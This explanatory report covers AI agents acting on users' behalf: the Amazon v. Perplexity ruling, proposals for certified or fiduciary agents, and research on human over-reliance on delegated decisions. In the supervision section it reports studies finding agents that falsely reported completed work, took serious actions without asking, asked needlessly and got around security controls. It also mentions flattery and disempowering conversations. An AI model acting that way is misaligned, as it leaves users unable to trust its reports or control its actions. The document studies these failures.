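In the main American court case, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering private customer accounts and creating security risks. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* also reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block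 agents because they cannot see its advertising.

In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, after finding strong evidence that it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without permission. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. It reasoned that Perplexity's users had "accessed" Amazon through the agent, so Perplexity itself probably had not. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may enter online platforms for their users. The judges wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To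 Block Perplexity* (2026).

In the case over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-fraud laws, and the lawsuit continues. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar traffic from such agents. The ruling does not stop a shop from blocking agents technically, suing over a breach of its terms or closing a customer's account. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

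The ruling could also work against users in a dispute over money. If Ana is treated as the person accessing Amazon when her agent does, a bank will argue that she also made the agent's purchases. A court would not have to accept this, because access to a computer and authority to make a payment are separate legal questions. But users who want the law to treat an agent as an extension of themselves may find it hard to disown its purchases.

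#### Certified agents

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that a platform must admit agents that meet a certified standard and may refuse the rest. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software use her existing privileges, within a limited scope and for as long as she permits. The paper's economic model compares this compromise with two alternatives. If the platform can exclude any agent, users and developers hesitate to invest in something it can shut out later. If users can send any agent they like, developers spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people.

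The standard would require explicit, revocable authorisation, records that outsiders can audit, and limits on data and traffic. In the paper's simulations, this arrangement loses less value than the other two, but Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from a real dispute. The result also depends on who writes the standard. Banks could set requirements that only their own agents met, and developers could lobby for requirements too weak to protect anyone.

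### What a fiduciary duty would add

A fiduciary duty would require an agent to be loyal, whereas certification might only make it secure. Human fiduciaries such as trustees must put the client's interests ahead of their own, take reasonable care, follow the terms of their authority, protect confidences and account for what they have done. For Ana's assistant, the duty of loyalty would rule out secret commissions, and the duty of care would probably require it to check whether her January profile still fitted her before making a trade in July.

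The duty would have to fall on the provider, because software has no assets to pay damages with. In the US, robo-advisers registered as investment advisers already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, as staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed in 2017. A shopping agent is not normally an investment adviser, and it is less clear when a general assistant that discusses a user's portfolio becomes one.

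The first argument for extending the duty is that Ana cannot measure how much weight her assistant gives to its provider's income, while the provider knows more about her finances than most shops or banks do. A person who managed her accounts under a power of attorney would owe her this duty, so a company should not escape it by giving the same job to software. The provider can also test its agent on thousands of cases and correct a fault for everyone, while each user discovers mistakes one at a time.

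Opponents can point out that the duty is vague when a user's wishes and interests conflict. If Ana asks for the cheapest health plan but the assistant's analysis indicates that she needs a better one, it is unclear which plan the assistant should choose. A provider that feared lawsuits might demand approval for every purchase or refuse any task involving money. It might also charge for a service that advertising had made free, which would hurt people who already cannot afford an adviser. The duty is also excessive for small purchases such as a bag of coffee, though it makes sense for a pension.

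This last objection is a reason to make the duty depend on the task. An assistant with discretion over someone's investments resembles a portfolio manager closely enough to owe the same duty. For ordinary shopping, narrower rules could prevent most of the disloyalty at less cost. Providers would have to disclose any payment from a seller, obey numerical limits and keep records that the user can show to a bank.

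Even a fiduciary does not insure its client against honest mistakes. If the provider had taken reasonable care and the agent still bought Ana a laptop that could not run her accounting software, she would have to return it herself.

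## How people come to rely too much on delegated decisions

Ana can return a laptop that will not run her accounting software, but only if she notices the problem in time. Approvals, refunds and audit trails depend on a person checking what the assistant has done, and people who delegate to save time have a reason to check less. Checking less is sometimes fine, but it becomes over-reliance when they accept advice or an action that is wrong and they could have done better themselves.

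### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Willingness to delegate is what Ana says she would let the assistant do for her. Trust is an attitude. *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance* defines it as the belief that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what Ana does with the assistant's output, and whether she relies on it too much also depends on how good that output is.

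People don't always rely on an assistant as much as they trust it. Ana might distrust her assistant but approve everything it suggests because she is busy, or trust it completely and still pick her own funds because she enjoys doing so. Trust is also hard to measure. Researchers have used questionnaires, eye movements and sweat, and *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* cites a finding that these measures agree very little. A high trust score is therefore weak evidence that someone relies on an assistant too much.

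When advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer - initial answer)/(advice - initial answer)

Suppose Ana plans to put 40 percent of her money in stocks. Her assistant recommends 70 percent, and she settles on 64. The weight she gave the advice is (64 - 40)/(70 - 40) = 24/30, or 0.8. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

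We can't tell from the 0.8 whether she should have listened, because that depends on how much stock suits her. The mean-variance formula can illustrate suitable amounts for three levels of risk aversion (γ), if we set aside the separate limit on what she can afford to lose.

| Best share in stocks | Yearly cost to Ana of holding 40 percent | Yearly cost of holding 64 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent (γ = 6) | $100 | $710 |
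| 51 percent (γ = 3) | $30 | $40 |
| 77 percent (γ = 2) | $220 | $30 |

The weight of advice is 0.8 in every row. In the top row, the advice was much worse than her own plan, so following it was over-reliance. In the bottom row, the advice was better, and she should have followed it more closely. In the middle row, the recommended 70 percent was further from the ideal than her 40 percent, but it was in the right direction. She was right to consider it but gave it too much weight, since a weight of about 0.4 would have brought her almost exactly to the ideal of 51 percent.

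Later market returns can't show whether the choice was right either. If stocks rise, Ana will earn more with 64 percent in stocks than with 40, even if 64 percent was reckless for someone without a salary. To measure over-reliance, researchers need tasks with a known right answer that doesn't depend on luck.

The formula also fails when the advice matches the initial answer, because it then divides by zero. This will often happen with a personal twin, because it will suggest what its user already had in mind. The formula also doesn't work if Ana delegates a decision without thinking about it first, because she has no initial answer.

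When researchers know which proposals are right, they can count how many wrong ones a user accepts and how many right ones the user rejects. Suppose an assistant proposes 100 trades to its user, Ana, and 90 are right. If she approves them all, she makes ten mistakes. If she grows more suspicious and rejects six of the wrong trades along with 15 of the right ones, she makes 19. She now relies on the assistant less, but her decisions are worse unless a bad trade costs more than 2.5 times as much as a missed good one.

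### What people say and what they do

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and said how much of it an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel had the highest average score, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Personal finance was in the middle, at 2.07, but answers were divided. For financial tasks, 17 percent of answers were "the entire amount" and 19 percent were "none", both among the higher figures for any area.

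Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with almost half a point more delegation, after controlling for other factors. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the task before or expected it to save them money. They worried a lot about privacy in personal finance, but privacy worries did not predict how much they wanted to delegate once other factors were controlled for.

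Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. Many participants described such arrangements, including one who wanted an assistant to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. However, participants explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8 percent of the descriptions. They were asked how the AI should do the task, so some may have taken approval for granted, but a designer should not assume that they did or that they would ask for it. The sample also leaned towards people with a positive attitude to AI (62 percent), and no participant faced the consequences of their choices.

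In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) observed people choosing between doing tasks themselves and using an agent. They built a web application for managing posts and user accounts, and had 73 students complete 16 tasks in it, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary menus and buttons, a second could also ask an AI assistant to do the work, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

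Students used the assistant as much for deleting things as for tasks that only involved reading, so they were not delegating according to risk. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task of either kind, compared with 0.35 per task that created something and 0.25 per update, though these differences could be chance. Differences between students mattered far more, accounting for about half of the variation in use. Instructing one group to rely on the assistant raised its use only modestly, and some students in that group hardly used it.

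The assistant saved effort but no measurable time. Students with instructions to use it averaged 5.7 clicks, compared with 10 for those without it.

These results suggest that delegation may be partly a personal habit. If so, someone like Ana, who lets her assistant order groceries, might let it trade shares just as readily. But the records existed only for the experiment, so a wrong deletion would have done the students very little harm. Message counts also don't distinguish careful requests from careless ones, and Dizon and colleagues did not measure whether students accepted mistakes.

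An experiment on financial twins is closer to Ana's situation but provides even less evidence about behaviour. *Financial Digital Twins and Conversational AI in Robo-Advisory* (2026) randomly assigned 336 adults to read about one of four robo-advisers. Each description paired either a standard profile or a digital twin with either a plain dashboard or a conversational AI. All four robo-advisers recommended the same portfolio.

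The twin made the service seem more personal but also raised privacy concerns. Participants' stated willingness to use the service rose most clearly when the twin was combined with conversational AI, though only on some questions. Better advice cannot explain this increase, because the portfolio never changed. The increase does not show over-reliance either, because the portfolio may have been suitable and nobody invested any money. The researchers recruited a convenience sample through professional and academic networks, and several measures combined questions whose answers did not agree well with one another.

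### Experiments with a right answer

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) provide better evidence of over-reliance in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They gave 248 people an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The plans were sound for three tasks: setting an alarm, booking flights and organising a trip to Japan. They were flawed for the other three, which people in a pilot study had rated as riskier: exchanging currency, paying off $12,000 of credit card debt and booking a television repair.

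The currency task shows how a plausible plan can fail. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of them. Among participants who could not edit the plan, between 80 and 89 percent trusted it. After watching the agent carry it out, more than half still trusted the outcome, although it was wrong every time.

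Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, and some could do both. The remaining participants could do neither.

| What participants could do | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54% |
| Correct each action | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

The differences could be due to chance, but the averages combine opposite effects. Editing the plan fixed the currency exchange for 10 to 13 percent of participants but made the alarm task fail more often, because some people introduced errors into a correct plan. Correcting each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not fit the request. Success rose from about 5 percent to about 22 percent. Getting involved also took more mental effort.

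People who knew more about automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded, as were people who generally tended to trust such systems.

The riskier tasks in the experiment were also the ones with flawed plans, so the results do not show that people are more careless when the stakes are high. Trusting a flawed plan could also be reasonable, since the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78 percent of the time without help, despite the flaw in its plan. The money was imaginary, and participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result.

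The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that was already old in 2025, and current agents would rarely fail at a step that combines two transactions. But the finding about people may hold for longer. They approved a plan because it looked reasonable, and better models write more convincing plans. These models will probably make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to spot.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes experiments in which participants made simulated life-or-death decisions from ambiguous evidence, then heard from an AI that sometimes disagreed. They often changed their minds when it did, although it had introduced itself as fallible. Its recommendations were random, so anyone whose own judgement was better than a guess did worse by deferring to it. However, the participants did not know the advice was random, and some deference to a second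 opinion is sensible when the evidence is unclear.

### Who feels responsible

People may also delegate because doing so makes a decision feel less like their own. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The human's perceived control also fell.

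Part of this effect was built in, because the descriptions specified how much authority the human kept. It is also reasonable to hold someone less responsible for a decision they hardly influenced. But if Ana's assistant makes a bad trade within the authority she gave it, she may feel that the mistake was the assistant's, even though her bank's terms treat the transaction as hers. People who feel less responsible for their assistant's decisions also have less reason to check them.

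*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examined choices that affected other people's payoffs. Participants played economic games and could let a language model decide for them. They delegated least, about a quarter of their decisions, in a game where two players did best by cooperating. They delegated more than half when deciding whether to trust another player. Participants who delegated also didn't have to write a justification, so they may have done so to avoid effort as well as blame.

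Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people cheated more when they could give a machine a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible, without spelling out a lie. Suppose Ana asks for the lowest possible insurance premium, and her assistant leaves a health problem off the form. If she suspected that it would, the problem is that she could get what she wanted without asking for it, rather than that she relied on the assistant too much.

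### The burden of supervision

Constantly supervising an agent can take more time than the agent saves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a Reddit user's complaint that having to watch most of an agent's actions made a job take several times longer than doing it alone. The researchers searched 163,487 posts for cases in which an agent did a task in a way its user had not expected. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 kinds.

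In about 10 percent of the failures, an agent misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent had reported updating a file that it had left unchanged. Such errors undermine the common practice of letting an agent work and reading its report afterwards. Ana needs a record from her bank or broker because the agent's summary could contain the same mistake as its work.

Agents took serious actions without asking in 4.2 percent of the failures reported in the posts, and asked unnecessarily in 1.2 percent. These figures do not measure how often either happens in general, because people choose what to complain about and most of the posts came from communities interested in software.

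Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 frequent users of agents to rate how serious and how noticeable five kinds of failure would be. The users generally expected the failures they considered most serious, such as an agent getting around a security control, to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, a person who sees no problems has learned little about whether the worst ones are happening. But these were opinions about written scenarios, and the study did not test which failures people could detect.

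People who had experienced a particular failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than others did, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to catch and repair it. The result could also come from who answered, since someone who never noticed a hidden failure would not report having experienced it, and people who had suffered badly may have stopped using agents.

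Nearly half of the participants were software engineers, who can often undo an agent's work. One discarded all of an agent's unwanted changes, made the correction by hand and rated the failure as only slightly serious. Ana cannot bring back the earlier share price after a mistaken sale, so the confidence that programmers gain from mistakes they can easily undo may be a poor guide for her.

People also don't recall failures reliably. When the researchers asked at the start for an example of a failure, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one. None mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it.

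#### Complacency or better supervision?

Anthropic's 2026 analysis of Claude Code, its programming agent, found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. This combination suggests that many people had stopped examining every step and were watching for signs of trouble instead, although the increase in automatic approval alone could look like complacency.

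This can be a sensible change. Suppose Ana's assistant proposes 100 purchases and two are wrong. She spends a minute on each proposal and catches one of the mistakes. If a mistake costs her $20 after returns, she has saved $20 in 100 minutes, or $12 an hour. If the proposals are trades and a mistake costs $500, the same attention is worth $300 an hour. She could reasonably stop approving groceries and keep approving trades. (A spending ceiling would limit the damage from the groceries she no longer checks.)

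Having to approve every request can also be worse than checking selectively. If Ana gets fifty requests a day, she may start tapping "approve" without reading and miss the one that matters because it looks like the rest. The approvals would then take up her time without protecting her.

Counting approvals cannot separate complacency from good judgement. Better measures are whether people slow down for expensive or irreversible actions and how many mistakes they miss. With users' consent, a provider could occasionally insert a wrong proposal that it would never carry out, such as buying a fund with an excessive fee, and count how many people catch it. If a user approved that purchase as quickly as a bag of coffee, that would be good evidence of complacency.

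People can interrupt an agent only if it acts slowly enough. A programmer can watch an agent edit files for ten minutes and stop it, but a trade may be over in less than a second. Ana therefore has to supervise trades beforehand, by setting limits and approving large changes.

### Losing the habit of deciding

A person who stops making decisions may become less able to judge them. *Agentic Loafing* argues that users risk becoming "mere validators" of what an AI produces and losing their critical judgement. If Ana approves fund recommendations for five years without comparing funds herself, she might no longer recognise a high fee.

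The claim that delegating decisions erodes people's skills rests mainly on argument rather than measurement. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier research in which office workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, but less effort on a task does not prove a lasting loss of ability. Losing a skill can also be a fair exchange. For example, few people regret being unable to calculate a mortgage payment by hand. But Ana needs to keep the skills she uses to supervise the assistant, such as knowing how much money she needs, what she pays in fees and how to switch it off.

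Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment in Claude conversations looked for a broader loss of independence, in which an assistant distorts a person's beliefs, makes value judgements for them or takes over their decisions. Severe cases were rare, but users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Developers who rely on satisfaction scores could therefore reward this behaviour instead of detecting it. The researchers based their assessment of potential harm on the conversations, so they could seldom tell what people did afterwards or whether they would have made better decisions without the assistant.

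### When people rely too little

People also reject good advice from software. Wheeler and colleagues describe classic experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still did better than humans. Suppose Ana's assistant chooses the better of two funds nine times out of ten, and Ana does so eight times out of ten. If she stops using it after its first mistake, her error rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

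Other experiments in the same review found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. These results conflict with the findings of aversion partly because people rely less on algorithms when they consider a task subjective. Investing is partly objective and partly subjective, so Ana might trust her assistant too much on one part of a recommendation and too little on another.

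People may also care about who gives the advice. In *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*, Dolan (2026) reports that study participants were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI, mainly because they felt emotionally connected to the partner and felt that the partner cared about them. People were more willing to trust the AI when it had a human-like name or when it supported a human adviser.

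A human adviser might catch an AI assistant's mistakes, but a name doesn't improve its advice. A friendly name could help people overcome an unreasonable aversion to a good assistant, but it could also lead them to lose money by trusting a bad one. Muse lets users choose its name, which may increase their trust before they have any evidence of how well it invests.

Automated advice can correct mistakes that people make on their own. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research in which a language model designed to challenge financial misconceptions corrected them. An off-the-shelf model was little more effective than a prompt asking people to reflect. The article also suggests that people are more open with an AI about embarrassing financial problems because they do not expect it to judge them. Someone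 who has hidden a debt from her family and her bank might therefore get advice from an AI when she would otherwise get none.

*Beyond algorithmic trust* goes further and links trust in AI tools to more disciplined, long-term investing. This evidence is weaker because the study does not measure whether people made fewer mistakes. Disciplined investors may simply be more inclined to use such tools, and trust can also make someone stick to a bad strategy.

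*AI & Delegation and Source Labelling* (Webb, 2026), registered in January, describes a trial that should help to separate trust from behaviour. Participants choose credit cards and get feedback labelled as coming from either a bank's adviser or an AI. They then decide whether to accept or override a recommendation from the same source. The trial tests whether a bank's good reputation prevents the loss of confidence in an AI's advice that usually follows an error. If it does, customers might keep using useful advice from a good assistant, but they could also stay loyal to a poor one.

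### Remedies that researchers have tested

A good remedy should make people reject more bad advice but not more good advice. Few of the tested remedies clearly do this.

| Remedy | What happened in experiments | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining each recommendation | People followed the AI more, but their joint accuracy did not improve | A convincing explanation can support a wrong answer |
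| Making people think before they accept advice | Over-reliance fell | People found the process less convenient or satisfying |
| Letting people edit an agent's plan | They repaired some bad plans | They also damaged some good ones |
| Letting people correct each action | Results improved on one of six tasks | It took more effort, with no reliable gain overall |
| Designing the AI to challenge misconceptions | It corrected them | An ordinary assistant did much less |

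The results for explanations and for making people think come from earlier experiments that Wheeler and colleagues review. Researchers call the second method cognitive forcing. Ana's assistant could use it by asking her to write down how much she wants in stocks before showing its recommendation. This would make her think about her own circumstances and give her an answer to compare with the advice.

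If the assistant asked Ana to justify every bag of coffee, she would find it inconvenient and turn the feature off. Cognitive forcing is better suited to the few decisions that could cost her a lot, such as changing her mix of investments or raising a spending limit.

An assistant that challenges its user is promising because she does not have to spot the error herself. Such challenges would also counteract sycophancy. But they work against her if the assistant is the one that is wrong. If it still assumed that Ana earned a salary, it might confidently argue her out of a sensible decision to hold less in stocks. It would be safer for the assistant to begin a challenge by showing her the facts it had assumed, so that she could correct them.

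Other proposals remain untested. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents offer a dry run, so the user can see the whole task before anything happens, and show evidence of the result, such as screenshots, instead of only a written report. Dizon and colleagues recommend confirmations, previews and reversible actions because their students were willing to delegate deletions. Their assistant opened the changed page after each action so the user could check it. They did not compare it with an assistant that lacked this feature, so the feature's effect is unknown.

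None of these experiments followed real users of a personal twin over time. Most gave people a single session with an unfamiliar system or a written scenario. They can show that people accept mistakes on the first day, but not whether Ana would become more careless after a year of good recommendations or learn which kinds of recommendations to question. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who had given a twin real money, record what each person would have chosen without the twin, and check regularly how many of its mistakes they caught.
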